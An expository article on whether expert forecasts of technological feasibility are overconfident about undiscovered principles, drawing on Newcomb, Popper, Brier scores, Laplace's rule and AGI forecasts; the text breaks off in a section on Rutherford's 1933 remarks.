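# Are expert forecasts of technological feasibility overconfident about principles not yet discovered?

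## What a feasibility forecast claims and how overconfidence is measured

A feasibility forecast is a judgement of whether people can make a technology work, with or without a date. Scientists and engineers have made such forecasts about technologies such as aircraft, nuclear power and artificial intelligence (AI). Some are verdicts of impossibility, in which an expert claims that nobody can build the technology or that nobody will build it for a stated long period. Whether a technology is feasible may depend on an unknown principle, meaning a law, phenomenon or basic method that nobody had discovered when the expert made the forecast.

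The astronomer Simon Newcomb made this dependence explicit in his forecast about flight. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine had failed its trial, Newcomb published an article on the outlook for such machines, and a chapter of the same title closes his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He thought it had been shown, about as completely as any physical fact can be, that nobody could combine "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" into a practicable machine for flying people over long distances.

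Newcomb's argument depends mainly on a law of scale. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each pound has half as much wing to support it. A watchmaker's model might lift a button, but if it were enlarged enough it could no longer lift itself, and Newcomb doubted that a machine of any size would carry a person. Alexander Graham Bell had objected that a designer could change the model while enlarging it. Newcomb granted this and restricted the law to machines of a single design, but he kept his conclusion.

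Newcomb also wrote that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, with some new force to exploit it, would change his answer, as would a way of reversing gravity. "We want a great discovery, not a great invention," he wrote, and he declined to set limits on discovery. In a 1901 magazine essay, *Is the Airship Coming?*, he had already considered flight with a revolutionary discovery separately from flight without one. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903 without a new force or any such material.

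We can conclude little about experts in general from one expert's error. We need to know whether their feasibility forecasts are systematically too confident and, if so, whether experts are too sure that technologies will arrive soon or that they never will. We also need to know whether undiscovered principles explain the overconfidence.

### Four claims behind the word "impossible"

Newcomb's essays contain four different claims, and evidence that refutes one of them can leave the others standing.

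| Claim | Newcomb's example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics or mathematics forbids it | Squaring the circle | A flaw in the proof, or in the law behind it |
| Nobody can do it by known means | A person-carrying machine of steel, cloth and wire, driven by steam or electricity | A working machine made from known parts |
| It is possible but far off | A substance that contracts like a muscle under an electric current | Success much sooner than the expert allowed |
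| It is possible but uneconomic | An airship that crosses the Atlantic but cannot compete with steamships | A service that pays its way |

Experts have the best grounds for confidence that a technology is impossible when a proof or a well-tested law rules it out. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, give the example of perpetual motion, since anyone who accepts the conservation of energy stops expecting such machines. A claim that something is impossible by known means is much weaker. If somebody had flown in 1903 by cancelling gravity, Newcomb's claim about known means would still have been right. But he also moved towards the stronger claim when he asked whether flight, like squaring the circle, might be a problem that people must finally give up.

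Cost is another separate question. A reader of *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observed that inventors have built aircraft that can drive on roads. Turning them into a transport system is a different problem that involves safety, automation and policy. A forecaster who said "no flying cars" was right or wrong depending on whether they meant the vehicle or the transport system.

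Anyone scoring a forecast must therefore first settle what the expert claimed. Armstrong and Sotala advise restating each prediction in a form that events could refute, without strengthening or weakening it. One of their examples is Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. As a prediction, this rules out very little, although it seems at first to rule out AI altogether. A program could still outperform every human in every situation that humans ever meet.

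A principle can also be unknown to everyone or unknown only to the forecaster. *The Achievement of Flight*, a history of aerodynamics, describes the Wrights' flight as the end of a long and faltering search for basic aerodynamic knowledge. The Wrights flew in December 1903, so they presumably had most of the knowledge they needed in October, when Newcomb's article came out, but Newcomb did not have it. He had allowed for principles that nobody knew, and his mistake was about what people could do with the materials and forces already available. Consulting more people, especially aircraft builders, might have corrected that mistake, but it could not have supplied a principle that nobody knew.

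### Insight and grind

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, which comes from steady effort along known lines, from progress by insight, which depends on a new idea. People forecast grind tolerably well because they get feedback on it. Video games come out late, but seldom absurdly late, even though making one takes a lot of creative work. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is the extreme case, because the efforts of many engineers average out into a predictable curve. Trend extrapolation, or forecasting by continuing a measured past trend, suits progress by grind.

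Their example of a problem that requires insight is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2012, they thought its age suggested that a proof was not close, and that any estimate of when one would arrive would need far larger error bars than an estimate of grind. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026. A new technology can be even harder to forecast, because mathematicians knew exactly which statement they wanted to prove, whereas nobody could list the insights that human-level AI might need.

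A forecaster with no trend to extend can instead use a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. This doesn't require a theory of the missing idea, but the forecaster must be able to defend the choice of cases, and people who disagree about whether a problem needs a new idea will also disagree about which past cases are comparable.

That prior disagreement can matter more than anything else in the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala complain that many writers expected AI once computers reached some measure of the brain's power, without showing that more computing power would be enough. The dispute is still open, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call it arguably the central one in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that does most economically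 valuable work at or above human level. Those who think that larger versions of present systems, with incremental improvements, will suffice tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. The more sceptical of those who think a new approach is necessary expect it in the 2050s or later. It can also be hard to tell in advance whether a technology needs a new principle. Another reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* suggested that nuclear fusion might need only grind, then added that the two categories may be especially fuzzy before anyone knows the details.

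### Calibration, the Brier score and ranges

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated expert gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. If three in ten happen, the expert was too confident that they wouldn't. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill, because a forecaster who gives every project in a group the correct base rate is calibrated over the group but doesn't help distinguish the promising projects from the hopeless ones.

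The Brier score is a penalty that takes account of both. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it at a time when, as Brier (1950) explained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness for their forecasts. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, write *p* for the stated probability and *x* for the outcome, with *x* = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one forecast is

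(*p* − *x*)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts. Lower is better. An expert who gives a technology a 10% chance and then sees it work scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it does not work, the same forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Somebody who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

The Brier score penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. An expert who says 10% about events that happen 30% of the time has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

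An expert asked in what year something will become feasible can answer with a range. The characteristic error is overprecision, which means giving ranges so narrow that the true value falls outside them more often than claimed. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes this from overestimating one's own performance and from wrongly thinking oneself better than other people. In the studies it reviews, the ranges that people gave with 90% confidence contained the right answer less than half the time. It also points out that on a question with two possible answers, being too sure of an answer and overestimating one's own performance are the same error. Ranges separate the two, so they are the better test when experts are willing to give them.

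Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposes that people's ranges are too narrow because they neglect all the ways they could be wrong, which are too many to consider. An undiscovered principle is a way of being wrong that no forecaster can describe in advance, so if this theory is right, feasibility forecasts should be badly overprecise. Testing that inference requires scored forecasts.

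Weather forecasters are well calibrated because they soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast a technology thirty years ahead don't get that feedback, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is to select superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Another is structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for drawing probabilities from experts and combining them. It may test each expert's calibration with seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know. Both methods depend on calibration carrying over from questions with known answers to ones that can't yet be checked. Sarma and colleagues warn that it may not carry over from short, well-specified questions to the arrival of AGI, and they see no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh AI researchers' forecasts against those of superforecasters.

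### Why one miss proves little

Suppose an expert gives each of 20 proposed technologies a 5% chance of working within ten years. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, we should expect one of them to work (20 × 0.05 = 1), and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. So even when the expert is perfectly calibrated, a critic looking back after ten years will, more often than not, find a technology that worked despite the expert's 5% forecast.

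If 20 independent outcomes each have a 5% chance, as the expert said, exactly two will occur about 19% of the time, exactly three about 6%, and four or more only about 1.6%. Four or more successes would therefore be fair evidence that 5% was too low. Fewer than four would be only weak evidence that 5% was right. If the true chance were 20% each, four times the expert's figure, four or more successes would occur only about 59% of the time, and an observer would miss the error in the remaining 41%.

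Independence is a strong assumption here, because one undiscovered principle could affect many proposals at once. If all 20 proposals depend on the same discovery, which has a 5% chance of being made and would make every one of them work, then the expert's 5% is correct for each proposal, but there is also a 5% chance that all 20 succeed together. Several misses in one field within a few years may therefore count as only one surprise.

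### What "systematically overconfident" requires

A charge of overconfidence needs to rest on a fair sample of predictions. *Overconfident Pessimism* takes its title from the error of being too confident that something will not be achieved soon, and it opens with famous scientists who made that error. A reader asked how anyone could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. The author agreed and withdrew a claim, made in the essay's first version, that scientists the author had talked with were overconfident, because the outcomes of their other predictions were unknown. The author still maintained that a person cannot consistently say that the future of technology is very hard to predict and also that a particular technology is certainly more than fifty years away. Collections of failed predictions can also include quotations with no known source.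 Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* lists the widely repeated line in which Newcomb calls heavier-than-air flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", and notes that it always appears without a source.

Scoring the forecasts also requires probabilities, and Newcomb gave none. Reading his verdict as a 1% chance gives a score of 0.98, while reading it as 10% gives 0.81. The difference hardly matters for a single forecast, but over a hundred forecasts the choice of reading can determine whether the experts look calibrated.

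Measuring overconfidence requires known outcomes, but pessimistic and optimistic errors come to light at different times. A forecast of "not within fifty years" cannot be proved right until fifty years have passed, but it can be proved wrong at any time before then. "Never" can only be proved wrong. A forecast of "within ten years" can be proved right early, but it cannot be proved wrong until the deadline. Anyone who counts only the forecasts settled so far will therefore find pessimists' errors before their successes, and optimists' successes before their errors. Choosing only forecasts whose deadlines have passed avoids this bias, but it requires excluding "never" or giving it an arbitrary date.

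The last thing to measure is the direction of the errors. Experts can predict that a distant technology will arrive soon, or dismiss as impossible one that is near. If their misses fall about equally on both sides, the forecasts are overprecise and the ranges should be wider. If most fall on one side, the estimates themselves should shift to correct for it.

Even a sample that met all these conditions would not show what caused the misses. Attributing them to unknown principles would require finding that misses are more common for technologies that turned out to need a new principle than for those that needed only existing knowledge and steady work. Newcomb's famous verdict counts against that explanation, because existing knowledge and steady work were enough in that case.

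## Can undiscovered knowledge be forecast? The theoretical arguments

Newcomb was willing to say what people could do without a new discovery, but he set no limits on what they might discover. Some philosophers think no forecaster can do more than this, because nobody can predict knowledge that does not yet exist. If they are right, an expert has no basis for giving any probability, whether 5% or 95%, to a technology that depends on an undiscovered principle.

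### Popper's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the argument its best-known form in the preface, dated July 1957, to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the book's Spanish edition, sums it up in five statements:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
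3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of historical development that supports predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism, the approach to social science that makes historical prediction its main aim, therefore collapses.

The last two statements are aimed at Marxism and similar doctrines. Feasibility forecasts depend on the first three.

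The first statement applies to some technologies more than others. If a machine requires an unknown principle, its future depends entirely on the growth of knowledge. The Wrights' aircraft needed no such principle, so Popper's argument does not excuse Newcomb's mistake. Popper likewise rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge can influence them, and he allows predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions.

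Popper calls the second statement decisive and defends it in two ways. The short defence, as *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* quotes it in English, is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Popper found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. In his proof, which uses a technique he credited to Alan Turing, he argues that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, because it would reach the answer only after the event. He extends the result to whole societies of predictors, so scientists cannot escape it by predicting one another's work.

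Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, nobody has it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This does not show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that people will probably go on making discoveries that nobody anticipated, since they have made so many before. If past experience supports that prediction, it may also support a rough estimate of how often such discoveries will occur.

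The article also points out that people can foresee some important developments even if they miss others. For example, people predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set.

### MacIntyre's wheel and Deutsch's power stations

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the argument with an example he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, somebody predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the predictor has to describe a rim, a hub and spokes, and in doing so invents the wheel. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can coherently predict a radically new concept.

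The word "radically" makes a large exception. MacIntyre accepts that people could predict flying machines long before anyone built one, because the idea only combines the familiar ideas of a bird and a machine. Most feasibility questions are like this. An expert can ask whether medicine will ever stop people from ageing without being able to name the principle that would make it possible. MacIntyre seems to go too far in claiming that nobody could rationally have predicted the computing technology that depended on Turing's theorem of the 1930s, on the grounds that nobody could have predicted the theorem. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose calculating machine a century earlier, so a forecaster could have described the goal and estimated its probability without knowing the theorem.

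MacIntyre also argues from logic that no program could predict which unproved mathematical statements people will prove within ten years. He argues that the program would need a procedure for picking out provable statements, and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this for every statement in a system rich enough to express arithmetic. But the program he describes has to identify only some of the statements, and Church's result does not rule out a program that is right about some, or right nine times in ten.

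MacIntyre argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that social events lack the predictability that scientific explanation requires. Morrison (1972) objected in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* that there could then be no social science. MacIntyre's later account leaves more room for prediction. One regularity he thinks people can rely on is that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. This is a forecast about discovery, though it doesn't specify what the scientists will find.

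The physicist David Deutsch takes a stronger position. In an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, he imagines someone in 1900 forecasting energy use. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply power, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew about nuclear power might have wrongly concluded that people would burn much less fossil fuel, because nobody in 1900 could foresee an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

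Deutsch thinks the problem also applies to probabilistic forecasts. Noah's Notes, a personal website, quotes his view that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. He accepts probabilities when they come from an explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but in his view they have no way of estimating it for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy. By the same reasoning, a forecaster would have no basis for giving a 5% chance to a technology that needs an unknown principle.

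### Predicting the rate without the content

A physicist can predict how many atoms in a lump of radium will decay in a year without knowing which will decay next. The number of discoveries might be predictable in the same way. Someone can forecast that mathematicians will settle about five of a hundred open problems in the next decade without producing any of the five proofs, so Popper's proof does not rule out the forecast.

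A forum essay, *Refuting longtermism with Fermat's Last Theorem*, argues that nobody can estimate discoveries even approximately. Its main example is Andrew Wiles, who was close to giving up on Fermat's Last Theorem on the morning of 19 September 1994, when he suddenly saw the solution. He had badly misjudged his chances, although nobody was better placed to judge them. The essay argues that a player of Russian roulette can calculate the odds because the whole mechanism is known, whereas nobody knows how large an insight an unsolved problem still requires.

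One objection was that Wiles had no incentive to state an accurate probability and was not really trying to. The essay's author answered that Wiles had to decide whether to quit or persevere, and the reply was that he had persevered. Another objection was that Dmitri Mendeleev had used the periodic table to make real inferences about nature. The author answered that the periodic pattern was the discovery and the predictions merely followed from it. One reader objected that the author was now reclassifying every successful prediction as something other than discovery, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

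Wiles's misjudgment that morning is weak evidence against estimating rates, because it involved one person and one problem, while a rate covers many of both. He was also too pessimistic, and he made this mistake just before he succeeded.

The objection from trends is more serious. Popper distinguished laws, which hold everywhere and always, from trends, which can stop. *Why longtermism isn't an idea* uses this distinction to answer Max Daniel, a researcher who had argued that forecasting AI differs from forecasting the climate only in degree. The essay argues that climate forecasts depend on physical laws, while technology forecasts extend trends such as Moore's law. Radium's half-life also depends on a physical law, but no comparable law fixes the rate at which people make discoveries. A forecaster can allow for this by treating the rate as uncertain and giving wider ranges. Whether such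 forecasts are any good is then an empirical question, which researchers can answer by scoring them.

Deutsch's view does not support claims that a technology is impossible. If we cannot assign a probability to a discovery, we also cannot say that it will almost certainly not happen.

### Possibilities that nobody has listed

Many feasibility arguments work by elimination. An expert lists the ways a machine might work, finds a fault in each, and concludes that it cannot be built. This conclusion follows only if the expert has listed every way the machine could work.

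In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists accept a theory after eliminating its rivals, but have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that the evidence of their time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. For example, Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds particles that build the same part in the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered whether parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material.

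A forecaster can respond by reserving some probability for methods that nobody has listed. Suppose an expert gives one known method a 20% chance of making a technology work within thirty years, another known method 10%, some unlisted method 5%, and failure 65%, and for simplicity treats the four outcomes as mutually exclusive. Experiments then rule out both known methods. If the results were equally likely under the two remaining outcomes, the chance of an unlisted method rises to 5/70, or about 7%. An expert who had reserved nothing would still give an unlisted method 0%, and Bayes' rule could never raise that figure because it updates a probability by multiplying it.

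The right size for the reserve is hard to determine. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and nobody can calculate that for a hypothesis nobody has stated. Intuition is unreliable here, since experiments suggest that people neglect possibilities missing from a list. The best remaining guide is how often similar lists turned out to be incomplete, but the estimate depends on which lists count as similar. In reply to arguments like Stanford's, the philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach argues that most scientific work is recent and that the most successful theories have remained stable throughout it. On that view, the nineteenth century is a poor guide to how often well-tested theories fail today. Fahrbach's reply has less force for engineering, where the list consists of methods and people can add one without overturning any theory.

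### The chance that the expert's argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for combining an expert's probability with the chance that the expert's reasoning is faulty. They devised it for calculations of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth, but it works for any event. Write *X* for the event and *A* for the expert's argument being sound. Then

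P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

where P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* if the argument is sound. An expert's report supplies only P(*X*|*A*). Even when an expert calls something impossible, the claim is that P(*X*|*A*) = 0, and P(*X*) can still be greater than zero.

Suppose that an expert gives a technology a 0.1% chance of working within twenty years. Suppose also that the argument has a 95% chance of being sound, and that the technology would have a 20% chance if the argument were unsound. Then

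P(*X*) = 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01095

or about 1.1%, eleven times the expert's figure. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the second term, so if the technology does work, the likeliest explanation by far is that the argument was flawed.

The result depends heavily on the 20%, which is also the hardest number to justify. Finding a flaw in a proof that a machine is impossible does not show that anyone can build it. If the 20% were 2%, the answer would fall to about 0.2%, only twice the expert's figure. The correction also matters much less when the expert's estimate is less extreme. If the expert had said 10%, the original assumptions would give 10.5%.

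To estimate P(*A*), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 97% and the arithmetic 99%, the whole argument has about a 95% chance of being sound. As a rough check, they use retractions in biomedical journals, citing an estimate that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat retraction rates as a lower bound on serious flaws, because a paper can be wrong without being retracted.

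Two of their historical cases show the difference between an unknown principle and an ordinary oversight. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because it left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The formula counts both cases as failures of *A*. We can therefore use a record of experts' mistakes to judge how far to distrust their arguments, but not to work out how many of the mistakes came from unknown principles.

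One objection is that extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree, and say that the correction goes upwards in their examples only because the starting figures are so low. Doubt about an argument pulls an extreme forecast towards what we would believe without that argument. Suppose an expert's argument gives a technology a 95% chance of working within ten years, but the argument has only an 80% chance of being sound, and the technology would have a 20% chance without it. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 80%.

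Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so some doubt always remains. An independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce that doubt. If each of two independent arguments has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%, and the 1.1% in the first example falls to about 0.15%. But two arguments that rely on the same incomplete physics are not independent, so a missing principle could make both unsound.

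### Pleading ignorance and naming an earliest date

In *Overconfident Pessimism*, Luke Muehlhauser argues that nobody can consistently claim ignorance of the future and also "set strong lower bounds on technology development times". This argument does not depend on forecasters' track records. When he corrected the essay after a reader's question, he explained that he had not distinguished two meanings of "overconfidence". Psychologists measure overconfidence over many judgements with known outcomes. In everyday use, the word means more confidence than a person's information justifies, which a critic can sometimes detect in a single statement.

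Muehlhauser suggests that people make this mistake because they treat their own ignorance as information about the world. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years. Muehlhauser thinks that Wright looked closely at the difficulties, saw no way round them and took this as evidence that a solution was far away. Scientists may also feel properly sceptical when they deny that a technology will come soon, although the denial is also a prediction. One reader suggested that scientists find it safer to say a technology is fifty years off because a failed negative prediction harms their standing less than a failed positive one.

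The charge is sound against forecasts that claim certainty but much weaker against those that claim only a high probability. Two forecasters might both admit that they have no idea when a technology will arrive. One thinks that it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years, which gives it a 5% chance of arriving in the first fifty. The other thinks that it is equally likely to take 5 to 50 years, 50 to 500 years, or 500 to 5,000 years, which gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving in the first fifty. Neither can be certain that the technology is more than fifty years away, but the first can consistently say that it is very unlikely to arrive within fifty years. Their shared ignorance does not determine how they should spread probability over the possible dates.

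A firm earliest date therefore needs evidence of its own. One reader of the essay argued that we can be confident that practical travel near the speed of light will not come soon, because we know what it would require and every practical means of propulsion falls far short. Another suggested that a problem is probably distant if much easier problems of the same kind also look out of reach, and gave the example of the Lindelöf hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same mathematical function as the Riemann hypothesis. This is only modest evidence of a long wait, because the same new idea may solve both problems. The Lindelöf hypothesis follows from the Riemann hypothesis, so the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis established both.

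### Alternative routes and hidden obstacles

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists usually consider too few ways of reaching a goal. They imagine a chain of steps, find one that looks very difficult and conclude that the whole project will fail. But a technology needs only one approach to succeed. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme pursued several difficult approaches at once for this reason.

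Suppose a project has four steps. If there is only one way to do each step, and it has a 50% chance of working, the project has a 6% chance of success (0.5⁴). If there are three independent ways to do each step, each with a 50% chance of working, then each step has an 87.5% chance of success and the project has a 59% chance. A critic who considered only one way per step would underestimate the project's chances by a factor of nine.

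Here too, the approaches may not be independent. If they all depend on an unknown principle that has a 20% chance of being discovered in time, the project's chance of success cannot exceed 20%, however many approaches there are. Gwern accepts that some technologies have bottlenecks like this. One proposed way to produce heavily selected human genomes is to breed embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. Gwern thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for this. Synthesizing a genome from scratch can use any of several chemical methods, so Gwern expected it to succeed first. Gwern also accepts arguments from physical law, as long as the law covers every way of reaching the goal. To disprove cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, a critic would have to show that the relevant information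 in the brain is lost soon after death, not just multiply together the chances of each step in one particular plan.

Undiscovered facts can also make a technology impossible or harder to build than expected. Deutsch expects people to overcome ageing because no known law of physics or biology requires a maximum lifespan, but he admits there may be a deep, undiscovered reason why they cannot. Some physicists in the 1950s expected nuclear fusion power within about twenty years, but then found that hot plasma escaped from magnetic fields in ways they had not anticipated.

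Overlooked steps make forecasts too optimistic, whereas the overlooked routes in Gwern's argument make them too pessimistic. A plan with five steps, each 90% likely to succeed, appears to have a 59% chance of success. If it also needs three steps of the same difficulty that nobody has noticed, the real chance is 43%. We cannot determine from theory which kind of oversight is more common. It may depend on the expert's task, since a critic looking for a fatal flaw is likely to miss routes, while an engineer planning a particular project is likely to miss steps.

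### Estimating how often discoveries happen

Somebody who knows only that people have tried and failed for a certain number of years can use Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Assume that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before anyone tried, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then 1/(*n* + 1), and the probability of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within *m* more years is therefore

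*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 50 years of failure, the chance of success within another ten is 10/61, or about 16%.

The rule starts from a very optimistic assumption, since it gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year. Its answers also depend on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises that first-year chance to 12/13, or 92%. After fifty years of failure the choice of unit hardly matters, but the choice of starting date does. In late 1903, the rule would have given winged flight a 9% chance of success within ten years if attempts were counted from George Cayley's design of 1799, but 43% if they were counted from Otto Lilienthal's first glides in 1891.

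Laplace's rule also assumes that success is possible. After 800 years of failed perpetual-motion machines, it still gives a 1.2% chance of success in the next decade, although the conservation of energy rules them out. A forecaster can correct this by giving some initial probability to the technology being impossible. The correction is large because, under the rule, a possible technology would probably arrive early. If that initial probability is 50%, fifty years of failure reduce the chance that the technology is possible to 1 in 52, and the 16% chance of success in the next decade falls to 0.3%.

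Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed the optimistic starting assumption in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. These are starting probabilities that use only general facts about a problem, such as when people began working on it and how often comparable projects have succeeded. Davidson was estimating when AGI would arrive, counted attempts from 1956, when AI research became a field, and favoured a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. If the first-year chance is 1/*k*, the formula becomes

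*m* / (*n* + *m* + *k* − 1)

and Laplace's rule is the case where *k* = 2. With *k* = 300, the chance after fifty years of failure is 2.8% for the next ten. Allowing for impossibility now only halves it, because fifty years of failure are unsurprising if success was never likely to come quickly.

Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of by years, which can make a large difference when effort is growing. If effort doubles every decade, the next ten years will contain slightly more of it than the previous fifty. Laplace's rule, counting in units of the first decade's effort, then gives a 50% chance of success in that decade. This assumes that each unit of effort is worth as much as the last, which is wrong if researchers have already tried the easiest ideas. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%. He deliberately left out evidence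 about how capable AI systems already were, so he meant the figure as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence.

Mathematics has records of how long clearly stated problems remain unsolved. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected well-known conjectures from Wikipedia and found that the time they took to resolve fitted a half-life of about 117 years. This means that an open conjecture had about a 0.6% chance of being settled each year, whatever its age. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, the chance of success falls with each year of failure, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

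| Assumptions, after 50 years without success | Chance within ten more years |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting years | 16% |
| Laplace's rule, with an even initial chance that success is impossible | 0.3% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300 | 2.8% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300, with an even initial chance that success is impossible | 1.3% |
| Laplace's rule, with effort doubling every decade | 50% |
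| The half-life of well-known conjectures | 5.8% |

The highest estimate is more than 150 times the lowest, although all six are based on the same record of failure. Forecasters therefore need to defend their choice of assumptions as much as the forecast itself. But even the lowest estimate is well above zero, so a record of failure alone cannot justify near-certainty that a technology will not arrive within ten years.

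The half-life of conjectures is also an imperfect guide to technology. Many conjectures that mathematicians settled quickly never became well known, so the half-life is too long for ordinary problems. Every conjecture is also a precise statement that mathematicians know how to check, whereas a technology may depend on an idea that nobody has formulated. Finally, the half-life describes mathematics done by people. For the Riemann hypothesis, Laplace's rule and the half-life both gave about an 8% chance in 2012 of a proof by 2026. One proof at those odds is weak evidence against either method. If many old conjectures were settled within a few years, that would be strong evidence that AI had raised the rate, and forecasts based on the earlier record would be too pessimistic.

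## Famous verdicts of impossibility and what each had missed

Eminent scientists have sometimes declared a technology impossible shortly before somebody made it work. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected some of their mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but does not see, or will not accept, where they lead. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the available facts, but the vital ones "are still undiscovered" and the expert does not allow for them. Only a failure of imagination involves an unknown principle, and Clarke thought failures of nerve were more common.

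If Clarke is right, unknown principles explain only a minority of the famous errors. Checking this requires knowing what each expert said, what they lacked, and whether anyone else already had it.

### Comte and the chemistry of the stars

Clarke's first example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte. In 1835, Comte wrote that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies, but that "we can never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure", in the English version Clarke quotes. In 1859, Gustav Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun from dark lines in its spectrum. He and Robert Bunsen went on to show that each element emits and absorbs light at its own wavelengths.

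Clarke seems too generous in excusing Comte on the grounds that nobody could have imagined the spectroscope. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the Sun's spectrum by 1815, and in 1826 Henry Fox Talbot suggested that a flame's spectrum might reveal which substances were in it. Scientists had much of the evidence but not the law that connected it. Comte's more avoidable mistake was to say "never", which ruled out even methods that nobody had thought of, whereas Newcomb limited his verdict on flying machines to known materials and forces.

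### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, spoke about splitting atoms at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. His verdict on atomic energy survives in several versions:

- In the popular version, which Today in Science History gives, energy from the atom is "a very poor kind of thing" and anyone who expects power from it is talking moonshine.
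- The *Times* report of 12 September, reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, is similar, but Rutherford is discussing "these processes", in which physicists fire protons at atoms.
- A cable that the Otago Daily Times printed in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) has him saying that experiments had already proved the hopes to be moonshine.
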